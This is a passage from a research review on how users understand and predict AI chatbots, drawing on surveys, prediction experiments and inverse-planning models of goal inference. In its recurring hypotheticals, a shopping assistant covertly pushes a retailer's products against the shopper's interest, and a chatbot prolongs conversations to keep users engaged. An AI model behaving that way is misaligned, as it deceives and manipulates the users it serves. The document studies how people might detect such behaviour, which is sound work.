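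|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words should come next, from learned patterns | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a human in the background writes | 6% |

Experience with AI made little difference. Among regular users, 27% chose word prediction and 44% chose the database. On a separate question, about half of all respondents knew that "hallucination" refers to AI making things up, including 52% of non-users and 49% of users. That difference is too small to distinguish from sampling error, but there is no sign in these results that ordinary use teaches people how the system works.

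The 28% is close to the 25% that each of the four options would get if everyone guessed at random. The four shares add up to 100%, so the results contain no "don't know" group. But at most 24% of the sample can have guessed at random, because such guesses would spread evenly over the options and only 6% of respondents chose the hidden human. At least 39% therefore chose the database for some other reason. This calculation doesn't cover people who ruled out the hidden human and then guessed among the rest.

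The survey's wording may also have exaggerated the misconception. Many of the interviewees with the "super searcher" model thought that ChatGPT gathered information and then wrote a synthesis. None of the survey's options describes that, and the database option is probably the closest. The description is also partly right for some products, such as Copilot, that search the web.

Lin also treats "just autocomplete" as a misconception, which complicates the marking further. The phrase omits the later training on feedback, and any search, software tools or stored memories that a finished product adds. Word prediction is still the best of the four answers, but someone who chose it could have a poor idea of what a particular assistant will do, because the answer leaves out what training rewarded and what the operator asked for.

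*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) used focus groups to study laypeople's explanations of generative AI chatbots. Participants built their explanations by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own conversations with chatbots, and comparing chatbots with familiar objects. These explanations then shaped how they used the chatbots. Focus groups are useful for showing how people reason about an unfamiliar subject, but members hear one another's explanations, so researchers can't treat their answers as independent.

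### What users think happens to their data

Zhang and colleagues also asked participants how they thought ChatGPT uses people's input to improve. Eight thought input served only as a sign of quality, for example by showing whether users were satisfied with a response. Ten thought it became training data and could affect later answers. Language models can memorise parts of their training data and repeat them to other people, but participants who saw their input only as feedback found this hard to imagine. One of them couldn't see how a postal code in a prompt could affect a future response.

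Two participants in the training-data group believed that ChatGPT was training a personal model for each of them. One had noticed that its responses improved a great deal during a conversation. Lin's account suggests a simpler explanation: the network doesn't change during a chat, but its input includes the conversation so far. The participant was right about the behaviour but wrong about the mechanism, so someone in her position might expect the improvement to carry over into a new conversation when it wouldn't.

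### How people delegate long tasks to AI

Giving people a task can reveal beliefs they would struggle to describe. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, had 16 professionals, all early adopters of AI, write two briefs for a long project, one for a human colleague and one for an AI system. The briefs for humans set out goals and left room to explore, whereas those for AI gave detailed instructions meant to prevent any deviation. One participant reused the entire human brief for the AI but added a long note requiring it to check in at least once a day with its discoveries, any obstacles and its plans for the next day, and sooner if it was uncertain.

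The researchers inferred a mental model of AI as a literal executor from the briefs and the participants' comments. Participants expected it to follow the letter of an instruction and miss the intention. They also expected it to carry on when it should stop and ask, and one assumed it would "just steamroll right ahead". They thought it knew a great deal but needed carefully chosen background material, and that it could read an almost unlimited amount of whatever they supplied.

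The participants didn't run their briefs, because the researchers wanted to isolate the mental models behind them. The study therefore shows what experienced users believe about AI but not whether they are right. A detailed brief also doesn't show how likely its writer thinks a failure is. A participant who sees a 10% chance that the AI will fail to ask for help can sensibly add a sentence to prevent it, and someone who considers the failure certain could write the same sentence.

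Petridis and colleagues asked participants separately about their ideal AI collaborator, which helps to distinguish what they expected AI to do from what they wanted it to do. Participants wanted a collaborator that would question unclear goals before starting work. They also liked not having to motivate or persuade an AI, so they didn't want it to be like a human colleague in every way.

### Whom users think a chatbot serves

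Few surveys ask directly whose interests a chatbot serves. The closest are the Global Dialogues, repeated international surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project. The group's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* describes two of the survey questions: how far people trust AI chatbots to act in their best interests, and how far they trust AI companies to do what is right. Three rounds in 2025 each put these questions to about 1,000 people.

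The share of people who say they trust chatbots varies with the survey rounds counted. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* combines three rounds from March, May and August 2025, with just over 3,000 responses, and reports that 50% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interest. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports 58% for a single round, compared with 28% for elected officials. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* covers seven rounds and more than 6,000 people, and reports that 55% trusted chatbots and about 34% trusted AI companies.

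That last report also says that 58% of people trust chatbots *more than* their elected representatives. This differs from saying that 58% trust chatbots and 28% trust officials, because some people might trust both equally, and others might distrust both but distrust officials more.

Many people apparently separate an assistant from the company behind it. The woman buying a vacuum cleaner might be wary of the retailer and still trust the assistant, even though the retailer writes the assistant's instructions. But the two questions are also worded differently, which may explain part of the 21-point difference. The phrase "trust to act in your best interests" also doesn't isolate what people believe about the assistant's objective. Someone may answer no because they think the chatbot is incompetent, or yes because they have never considered a conflict between their interests and the company's.

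*Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral* reports another indirect measure, a June 2025 Verasight poll that asked 1,000 Americans whether generative AI was a "neutral" tool. About 39% said no, because it comes with built-in assumptions, 35% said it was neutral and everything depended on how people used it, and 26% were unsure. The assumptions could be political, cultural or commercial, so a "no" doesn't show whom the respondent thinks the tool favours.

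Interviews reveal more of users' reasoning. Four of Zhang's participants trusted OpenAI more because they didn't think it would sell their data or use it for marketing, while two others worried that it would. One man preferred ChatGPT to Bing's chatbot because he had seen targeted advertising after particular Bing conversations. He was inferring the company's motives from the advertisements, but the interviews couldn't establish whether the conversations had caused them.

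A more direct survey question would describe a conflict: "If the product that is best for you earns the shop less, whose interest will the assistant put first?" The options could include the customer, the shop, the company that built the language model and "don't know".

### Overrating one's own understanding

People tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They had people rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, write step-by-step explanations, and then rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower. The illusion was much weaker for knowledge of facts and procedures, where people can more easily notice what they don't know.

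A survey that asks "How well do you understand how chatbots work?" therefore measures confidence more than knowledge. Asking for an explanation first would probably make the ratings more accurate. It also makes sense to do this when asking users about the assistant's aims. The shopper may feel sure she knows why the assistant chose a machine until she has to say what would have changed its choice.

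### Questions that create beliefs

One of Zhang's participants described ChatGPT as a black box that sends messages to a model and returns an output, then added, "I never thought about that before." Her drawing was a sincere answer, but she may have formed the mental model while drawing it. Researchers could easily misreport it as a belief that had guided her use of ChatGPT for months.

In the same study, the researchers tried not to suggest worries to participants. The recruitment material didn't mention privacy, and the researchers explained how the system works only after participants had drawn it. Only three of the 19 participants raised the risk of memorisation before the interviewer did. After the researchers explained it to the other 16, four were surprised and more concerned, and three of those four said they might change what they disclosed. If the interviewer had begun with the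 risk, the researchers couldn't have told which participants already knew of it.

DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts tell chatbots things they keep from other people* reports an August 2026 survey and describes how people react once they learn how most AI companies use their chats. It found that 58% were uncomfortable with companies using their conversations to train AI. This figure measures attitudes to the practice, not how many people already knew about it. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy, so it has an interest in the result.

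Researchers can estimate how much a question's wording affects the answers by splitting the sample at random. They could ask half the shoppers an open question, "Why did the assistant recommend this machine?", and ask the other half whether it did so because the shop earns more on it. Suppose 10% mention the shop's profit in reply to the open question and 60% say yes to the closed one. The share who suspected the shop beforehand probably lies in between, since some people don't volunteer a suspicion they hold and others agree with one they have only just heard.

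### Stated beliefs and actions

What people say about an assistant may not match how they use it. Most of the participants to whom Zhang and colleagues explained memorisation remained unconcerned, yet 15 of the 19 had at some point protected themselves by removing details, giving false ones or asking only for general advice. One participant said that nothing bad would happen to her data but that she would still like to opt out of training for "peace of mind". Several participants disclosed personal information despite their worries because they thought the benefits were worth it or that their data was already available elsewhere. Their disclosures therefore do not show that they thought the information was safe.

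Researchers can check what people say about their use of an assistant against records of that use. Before their interviews, Zhang and colleagues examined 200 ChatGPT conversations from a public dataset, in a sample weighted towards personal details, and found identifying information in 106 of them. These users didn't know that researchers would read their chats, so they probably censored themselves less. But they weren't the people interviewed, so the study couldn't compare what a person said with what that same person did.

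*Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues that how people play a game with an AI can reveal their mental models, in addition to what they report. For a shop's assistant, researchers might similarly record whether customers look up a recommended product elsewhere before buying it. A customer who does may suspect the assistant of favouring the shop, or may always compare prices. If she checks house-brand recommendations far more often than others, suspicion becomes a more likely explanation, and a researcher can then ask her why.

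## How well can users predict what an assistant will do?

Researchers who watch customers use an assistant have to guess what they expect of it. In a prediction test, people forecast what the assistant will do in particular situations, and researchers score the forecasts against what it does. For example, a customer buying a vacuum cleaner might read ten questions from other customers and estimate, for each one, the chance that the assistant will put the store's own brand first.

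A user can predict what an assistant will do without having the vocabulary to explain how chatbots work, and the researcher doesn't have to interpret remarks like "it wants me to buy this". Everyone answers the same questions, so the researcher can compare users and count their errors. A proper scoring rule can also give users a reason to report what they expect the assistant to do rather than what they hope it will do.

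Prediction tests share some weaknesses with interviews. The questions can still make users suspect something they hadn't considered, and a prediction doesn't reveal the user's reasons for it. Most prediction tests so far have asked users whether an AI model will answer a factual question correctly, and haven't included commercial questions.

### Generalizing from one answer

People can't try an assistant on everything, so they judge it from the few answers they have seen. Vafa and colleagues measured how people make these judgments. Each respondent read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. The respondent then saw how the model had answered a different question, and could revise the estimate. Vafa and colleagues write the first estimate for question x and model f as b(x | f), and the estimate after seeing the answer to question x′ as b(x | x′, f).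 They call b(x | x′, f) the human generalization function.

The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two standard language model benchmarks and covered subjects from law and literature to logic puzzles. In a pilot survey with randomly chosen pairs of questions, most people's estimates didn't change. Seeing a model answer a question about a television sitcom, for instance, gives little reason to revise an estimate of its arithmetic. Because respondents earned a flat fee, some of the unchanged estimates may also reflect low effort.

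To find the pairs that do change minds, the researchers ran the survey in stages. After each stage they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would lead people to revise their estimates, and then used more pairs of that kind. They collected 18,972 examples. On a separate set of pairs, BERT ranked a pair that changed people's minds above one that didn't 81% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-4 and 60% for a baseline based only on whether the model's answer was right. People's generalizations therefore follow regular patterns. According to BERT's predictions, a wrong answer is more likely than a right one to change someone's estimate (46% against 32%).

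People's generalizations from one answer to another can be badly wrong. After seeing Meta's Llama-2 correctly answer a question about saving and income, respondents thought it more likely to get a basic arithmetic question right, but it got that question wrong. Llama-2 also correctly named what the philosopher David Hume considered the source of morality, but could not say which was clearly wrong, stabbing someone or taking away a child's games.

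Because of errors like these, a stronger model can do worse in use, as in the earlier example of the model that handles multivariable but not single-variable calculus. Vafa and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two models each get some questions right and some wrong, and the first correctly answers everything that the second does, there is always some pattern of use under which the second has the higher share of correct answers. The proof doesn't show how often this happens.

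To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared eight of them, using BERT's predictions of what people would believe. A model scores b, the believed chance of a correct answer, when it answers correctly and α(1 − b) when it answers wrongly, where α reflects how much mistakes matter. Setting α = 99 represents a cautious user who relies on the model only when at least 99% sure it will be correct.

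| Model | User relies on it above 50% | User relies on it above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best when mistakes carried a small penalty and worst when they carried a large one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence. But the high-stakes scores are very close together, and each is based on only 500 sampled pairs of questions. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on questions that the model gets wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people would give it a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. Alpaca, a much weaker model, has almost the same score.

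The score also barely reflects how many mistakes a model makes. Suppose one model gets 20 questions in 100 wrong, and people give those answers a 63% chance of being right. Another gets 60 wrong, and people give those answers a 61% chance. The first model scores lower at the 99% threshold, although it would give people wrong answers far less often. The table is therefore good evidence that people fail to foresee a strong model's mistakes, but weaker evidence that they would be better off with a weak model.

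No one seems to have published a repeat of the study with current models. The way people generalize may also have changed, as Vafa and colleagues expected it would once people understood the technology better.

### Expecting AI to find the same things hard

Users make some of these errors because they assume that whatever is hard for people is hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this assumption with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. An August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% of the problems correctly, and its success was almost unrelated to how hard people found them.

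Participants solved ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT (for 911 participants) or a randomly chosen person (for 222) had answered each one correctly. Unlike Vafa's respondents, they could earn a bonus for accuracy, under a rule designed to reward honest probabilities. Those judging ChatGPT gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, overestimating its accuracy on easy problems and underestimating it on hard ones. These errors nearly cancelled out, so their average estimate of 80% was very close to the true 82%.

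The same assumption affected what people learned from a single result. In a further task, participants saw whether ChatGPT had solved one problem and then revised their estimate for another. A success on a hard problem raised the estimate more than a success on an easy one, by about 13 percentage points across the range of difficulty. A failure on an easy problem lowered it more than a failure on a hard one, by about 5 points. This is a sensible way to judge a pupil, since someone who fails at simple addition will probably fail at algebra too, but it is misleading for a system whose mistakes don't follow that order.

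Outside mathematics, Dreyfuss and Raux studied Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. About 900 current or expecting parents read real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. Some saw mistakes that a person might make, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the question was which brand to buy. Others saw stranger mistakes, comparable to answering that question with a brand of baby food. Other parents had rated both kinds of answer equally useless, but the strange ones reduced participants' estimates of Dewey's performance by 80% more than the understandable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of those who saw the strange mistakes chose to receive a link to Dewey, compared with 49% of those who saw the understandable ones. Most of Dewey's answers are useful, so the strange mistakes made parents too pessimistic.

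### Predicting choices that have no right answer

An assistant that acts for a user often has to make choices that depend on the user's preferences, such as how much risk to take with money. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) studied how people predict such choices. In January 2025, 300 people in the United States made nine economic decisions for real money. They decided how much to bet, how much extra to ask for in return for waiting another 30 days, how much to give to a stranger, and how to play two strategic games. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose, on average, when acting for a busy human user. The chatbot was GPT-4o, though participants didn't know this. The table gives six of the nine results, in tokens unless marked otherwise.

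| Decision | People's average choice | Average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet from 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the stake | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Bet from 200, with a 50% chance of 2.5 times the stake | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Smallest payment in 60 days preferred to 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
| Gift to a stranger from 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
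| Guess at two-thirds of the average guess (0 to 100) | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In all nine decisions, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. He and colleagues call this anthropomorphic projection, the tendency to expect an AI's choices to resemble those of people in general. They distinguish it from self-projection, the tendency to expect the AI to choose as one would oneself. Their model of a participant's prediction has a parameter for each:

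prediction = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × people's average choice + r × (AI's choice − people's average choice)

A participant with accurate beliefs would have r = 1 and ρ = 0. Anthropomorphic projection lowers r, and self-projection raises ρ. Estimates of r ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so participants on average anticipated at most a fifth of the difference between GPT-4o and people. Estimates of ρ ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

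For the gift from 100 tokens, r was 0.20 and ρ was 0.35. According to the statistical model, someone who would give nothing predicts that the AI will give about 22 tokens, and someone who would give 50 predicts about 40. The two predictions differ by 18 tokens for the same assistant, and both are too low, since GPT-4o gave 49.

Participants made their own choices first, so they might have just repeated them as predictions. To check, He and colleagues included a tenth decision, a gift from 200 tokens, that participants predicted but never made themselves. People who had been generous in the other gift decisions also predicted a more generous AI in this one. Their bets were much less informative about this prediction. This pattern suggests that people project specific traits, such as generosity, and not just remembered numbers.

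The predictions are harder to interpret because participants earned 10 cents for each one within 10% of GPT-4o's average, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that the AI gives 50 tokens and a 40% chance that it gives none. Their expected value is 30, but answering 30 would never earn the bonus, while answering 50 would earn it 60% of the time. The rule therefore rewards a best guess rather than an average, and the answers don't show how sure participants were. But the payment rule doesn't obviously explain why generous participants expected a generous AI.

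Participants also didn't know which chatbot they were predicting, and chatbots differ widely in how much they give. When He and colleagues gave the same decisions to three other models, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a stranger none of its 100 tokens, GPT-4o mini gave 31 and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 89. Participants predicted 32 on average, which was far too low for GPT-4o but almost exactly right for GPT-4o mini. The estimates of r therefore depend heavily on the model and could be quite different for newer ones. Self-projection should be less sensitive to the choice of model, because two people who make different predictions about the same assistant can't both be right.

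In September 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted other people's choices instead of an AI's. Self-projection was about as strong as it had been for the AI. On average across the nine decisions, ρ for the AI was 0.87 times ρ for other people. But the average predictions about people were much more accurate. For the gift from 100 tokens, the average prediction was 24 and the true average was 20. Projection works tolerably well for predicting people because they resemble one another, so one's own choice is useful evidence about theirs.

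### How a better-aligned AI can leave users worse off

He and colleagues used a theoretical model to work out how these errors affect which decisions people hand over to an AI. In the model, a user faces a decision whose details she doesn't know, and she has three options. She can make her usual choice, which leads to an average loss, set here at 1 unit. She can study the details, which takes effort but leads to the right choice. Or she can delegate to the AI, in which case her loss is the square of the distance between the AI's choice and her ideal one.

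Suppose the AI's choices are off by 2.1, but the user anticipates only half of that (r = 0.5). If she delegated, she would lose 2.1², or 4.41 units, but she expects to lose 1.05², or 1.10. She loses only 1 unit with her usual choice, so she doesn't delegate. The developer then improves the AI so that its choices are off by only 1.9. She now expects to lose 0.90 units by delegating, so she delegates whenever studying the details would mean a larger loss. When she delegates, she actually loses 3.61 units, though she would have lost only 1 with her usual choice. The AI is better aligned with her than before, but she is worse off because she now relies on it.

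Accurate beliefs would have protected her, since she would have delegated to neither version. Further improvement to the AI would also help, because once it is off by less than 1, delegating is better than her usual choice. She will still hand over some decisions worth studying, though. The possible harm grows as r gets smaller. Even with r at 0.2, the highest value in the experiment, she would start delegating when the AI was off by just under 5 and would lose almost 25 units.

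Self-projection can also leave people with more unusual tastes better off. Suppose an AI chooses perfectly for the average person but ignores individual tastes, and ρ is 0.5. A user whose tastes differ from the average by 1.9 expects to lose 0.90 by delegating, but loses 3.61. A user who differs by 2.1 expects to lose 1.10, so she realises that the AI doesn't suit her and makes her usual choice, which loses only 1.

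These results describe an idealised user, and nobody in the experiment delegated anything. In practice, a user might check the AI's first few choices and stop delegating if they turned out badly. The risk is greatest when the user can't easily tell whether a choice was good, as with a vacuum cleaner that works but is overpriced.

### Judging an answer after reading it

Users often decide whether to believe an answer after reading it, rather than predicting it in advance. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared users' confidence in an answer with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it internally assigns to that answer. Across the main experiments, 301 participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was correct, without seeing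 the model's confidence.

Participants generally overestimated how accurate the answers were. The choice of questions may partly explain this. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and people used to better performance would naturally overestimate them.

A second measure, which is less open to this objection, is how often a correct answer gets higher confidence than an incorrect one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' own confidence scored 75% to 78%, but participants' confidence scored only 59% to 60%. The models therefore had information about their own reliability that their explanations did not convey.

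Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants also trusted an answer less if it began with "I am not sure" than if it began with "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, participants' estimates were more accurate and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions didn't improve, because they rarely knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

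A smaller experiment also found that confidence can rise much more than accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without and then with its explanation of an earlier answer. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. With explanations, accuracy was 80% or more when the follow-up changed only the wording, the context or a quantity, but 40% when it reversed an assumption in the original question.

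### Does practice help?

Everyday use doesn't seem to teach people to predict an assistant's choices. In the study by He and colleagues, participants who used generative AI at least two days a week, the sample average, were no more accurate than the others, and the two groups' average errors differed by only about 0.1 on a 100-point scale. Paying subscribers were no more accurate either, and neither frequent users nor subscribers showed significantly less self-projection. However, using a chatbot for tasks such as writing emails gives people little practice at predicting how it would bet.

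Practice on the task itself can help. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 45 people play a game based on 16 short spoken passages in French. For each passage, they heard the French, read a machine translation and saw a question about the content, which a separate AI system would answer using the translation. Before it answered, participants could have a professional retranslate any sentences they thought were mistranslated.

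A correct answer earned 12 points, minus a deduction for each sentence retranslated. For a four-sentence passage, retranslating one sentence left 9 points and retranslating all four left none. A wrong answer lost 6 points. To score well, participants had to predict which errors would matter. The researchers compared each score with the best possible score.

Participants generally came closer to the best possible score as the game went on. Those with intermediate French improved most, and fluent speakers, who started out better, also improved. Those with only basic French did not improve, and they tended to choose more and more sentences to be safe. Participants found it easiest to learn from incomplete or unnatural English and from errors caused by similar sounds or noise. They rarely noticed that the system did worse on sport than on science.

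Han and colleagues also tested two kinds of help, each with 15 participants. Highlighting likely errors led to the most correct answers (70%, compared with 65% without help) but the lowest average score, because people asked for retranslations of almost everything highlighted. A written transcript of the French gave the highest average score. It mainly helped people with intermediate French, while fluent speakers did worse with it than without it. These differences are uncertain because each combination of language level and type of help had only four to seven people.

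Even practice with feedback may fail if people start from the wrong assumption. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 participants chose 60 times whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or an AI, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was therefore to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI.

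Half the participants worked with an AI that had a name and appeared to type its answers. At the end, 55% of this group chose the best policy, and 34% gave everything to the AI. The other half saw the same AI described as a "black box", and 73% of them chose the best policy, while 15% gave it everything. Dreyfuss and Raux think the human-like presentation encouraged people to assume that an AI that is better at hard problems must also be better at easy ones. After learning that an assistant describes products accurately, the shopper may similarly assume that it must be equally reliable at recommending them.

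### From behaviour to objectives

Most of these tests can't show whom people think an assistant serves. The mathematics, trivia and translation tasks all have correct answers, which a user and an operator would both normally want. Someone who predicts that a chatbot will get a question wrong is expressing a belief about its competence.

The gift decisions in the study by He and colleagues come closer, because the user's interests conflict with the stranger's. In one version, the stranger received half a token for each token given away, and in another, two tokens. An assistant that maximized only the user's earnings would give nothing in any version. One that maximized only the combined total would give nothing when tokens lost value and everything when they doubled.

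| Stranger receives, per token given | People's average gift | Average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28 | 30 | 39 |
| 1 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| 2 | 29 | 33 | 64 |

GPT-4o gave more when each token did more good, which fits neither of these simple aims. Participants underestimated how generous it would be and hardly anticipated that its generosity would depend on how much good each token did. That dependence is better evidence of what GPT-4o is aiming for than its overall generosity.

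Their predictions are weaker evidence of what objective they thought the assistant had. Individual predictions varied widely, so an average of 32 doesn't show that most people expected a moderately generous assistant. Even someone who predicted exactly 49 might think that the assistant aims to be fair, or that it copies what people say they would do.

The conflict was also only between the user and a stranger. In none of these experiments had an operator, such as the retailer, given the assistant hidden instructions to serve the operator's interests. Someone could therefore do well on all of these tests and still not realize that an assistant recommending a vacuum cleaner has been instructed to serve the retailer's interests.

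## How do people infer an agent's goals from its behaviour?

The woman buying a vacuum cleaner can't see the retailer's instructions, so she has to infer from the assistant's behaviour whom it serves. People make similar inferences about one another all the time. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives the example of a woman walking down a street who suddenly turns and runs the other way. An onlooker may think she has changed her mind about where to go, or that she has finished one errand and is rushing to the next.

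Baker and colleagues argue that people reach such explanations by inverse planning. That is, they assume that the agent acts more or less sensibly to achieve a goal, and they work back from its actions to that goal.

### Working back from actions to goals

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

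P(goal) is how likely the observer thought the goal was before seeing the actions, and P(actions | goal) is how likely an agent with that goal would be to act this way in this setting. The observer multiplies the two numbers for each possible goal, then scales the results to add up to 1. Baker and colleagues assume that agents usually take efficient routes but sometimes don't, so one odd step doesn't rule out a goal.

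To test the theory, they showed 16 people 99 short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. They told participants that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. The animation paused before the alien arrived, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, the fastest route to B went through a gap in a wall, but the alien walked around the wall instead. Because of this detour, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the alien's latest moves suited both equally well.

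In a second experiment, 16 people saw longer stretches of the paths and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched an alien make one or more journeys and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. The table shows the correlation between four models' predictions and people's answers, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Model of the alien | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
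|---|---|---|---|
| Has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Can change its goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| May make a stop on the way to its goal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Is heading wherever its last move pointed | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last model, a simple rule of thumb, did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment. Most paths pointed clearly to one goal, so all the models made similar predictions. The rule failed mainly in cases like the detour, where people used the whole path to infer the goal. These cases are the best evidence that people do something like inverse planning.

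People also seem to adapt their assumptions to what they see. In the third experiment, some aliens made the same detour from several different starting points, and participants concluded that the aliens meant to stop there. A complicated enough goal can explain any behaviour, even a detour made by chance, so a repeated detour is better evidence of a purpose than a single one. Similarly, a shopper learns more about the assistant's goal if it recommends the same house-brand machine for a small flat, a large house and a workshop than if it recommends the house brand once.

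The experiments made inferring a goal easier than it is for users of an AI assistant. Participants knew that the alien had a goal, and in the first two experiments they had a list of possible goals. Under Bayes' rule, a goal with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, whatever the agent does. Someone who has never considered that a retailer might instruct the assistant therefore can't infer it from the recommendations alone, because something first has to make them think of it.

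More recent studies extend the approach beyond mazes. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), participants watched an agent start to rearrange some blocks and judged which of two final arrangements it intended. A planning model again matched their judgments better than a heuristic did. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) adds social relationships to the calculation, so an observer can infer the relationship between two people as well as their goals. In a shop, for example, the same recommendation means something different coming from a friend than from a salesman.

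### What costly choices reveal

Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that even young children expect others to weigh rewards against costs:

utility = reward of the outcome − cost of the actions

In this account, people expect an agent to choose the plan with the highest utility, and to do nothing if every plan's costs exceed its rewards. They then use Bayes' rule to infer the rewards and costs that would explain its choices.

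In one experiment, five-year-olds watched a puppet choose crackers when crackers and cookies were equally far away, and cookies when the cookies were closer. The puppet had chosen each treat once, but the children concluded that it preferred crackers. In another, two puppets took cookies from a low box and left the crackers on a high one. The children knew that one puppet preferred crackers and the other liked both equally. Asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children chose the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb.

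A choice reveals more about what someone wants when it takes more effort. Crossing town for a particular loaf of bread shows a stronger preference than buying it next door. Refusing a favour, however, reveals more when the favour is easy. Even two-year-olds seem to understand this. When two puppets refused to help operate a toy, the children judged the less competent puppet to be nicer.

This reasoning can mislead people about AI assistants, because writing takes an assistant much less time than it takes a person. A friend who writes two pages comparing vacuum cleaners has given up an evening, so the reader can infer that the friend cares. An assistant can write the same two pages in seconds, whether it serves the shopper or the retailer. A recommendation that costs the retailer money, such as one that sends the shopper to a competitor, is better evidence that the assistant serves her than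 friendly detail is.

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues stress that their theory describes how people *think* others make decisions. This way of thinking can be useful in everyday life even if people don't really calculate utilities, because it gives roughly the right answers about other people. It may not give the right answers about a language model.

### Suspecting a chatbot of prolonging the conversation

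Suppose a user thinks there is a 90% chance that a chatbot's aim is to help her and a 10% chance that its aim is to keep her chatting. The chatbot then ends an answer with a follow-up question. She thinks it would do this 60% of the time if its aim were to help, since such questions are often useful, and 90% of the time if its aim were to keep her chatting.

The calculation is simplest with odds. She starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the chatbot wants to keep her chatting, and each follow-up question multiplies them by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. After five questions in a row:

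1/9 × 1.5⁵ ≈ 0.84, which is a probability of about 46%

Now suppose instead that she says goodbye and the chatbot finds a reason to continue. She thinks this has a probability of 0.7 if it wants to keep her chatting and only 0.05 if it wants to help. This one event multiplies the odds by 14:

1/9 × 14 ≈ 1.56, which is a probability of about 61%

One prolonged goodbye is stronger evidence of a chatbot's goal than five follow-up questions. A helpful chatbot and an attention-seeking one behave in much the same way while the user wants to talk, but they should behave differently once she wants to leave.

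The same is true in the earlier shop example, where an assistant would recommend a clearly worse house-brand machine 90% of the time if it served the retailer and 10% of the time if it served the shopper. One such recommendation would raise the shopper's suspicion that it serves the retailer from 10% to 50%. But she can only draw this conclusion if she knows that the machine is worse, which may be what she was asking the assistant.

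The result for the five questions holds only if each one is separate evidence. But the chatbot may have a habit of ending every answer with a question. In an extreme case, the user might think that 60% of helpful chatbots and 90% of attention-seeking ones always do this, and that the rest never do. The first question would then raise her suspicion from 10% to 14%, and the next four wouldn't change it.

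The result for the goodbye depends heavily on the assumption that a helpful chatbot would prolong one only 5% of the time. A user who puts that figure at 30%, perhaps because she thinks the chatbot would be polite, would raise her suspicion only to 21%. Two people can therefore watch the same conversation, reason equally well and reach different conclusions. To find out why they disagree, a researcher needs to ask what behaviour they would expect under each aim, as well as which aim they think the chatbot has. Developers may also be able to train agents to act in ways that make their goals easier to infer.

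### Mistaking ignorance for preference

An agent may make a poor choice because it doesn't know about a better one. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, describe a woman named Alice who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by cutting through an unlocked building. If she doesn't realise the building is unlocked, she goes to the restaurant, and an observer may wrongly conclude that she prefers it.

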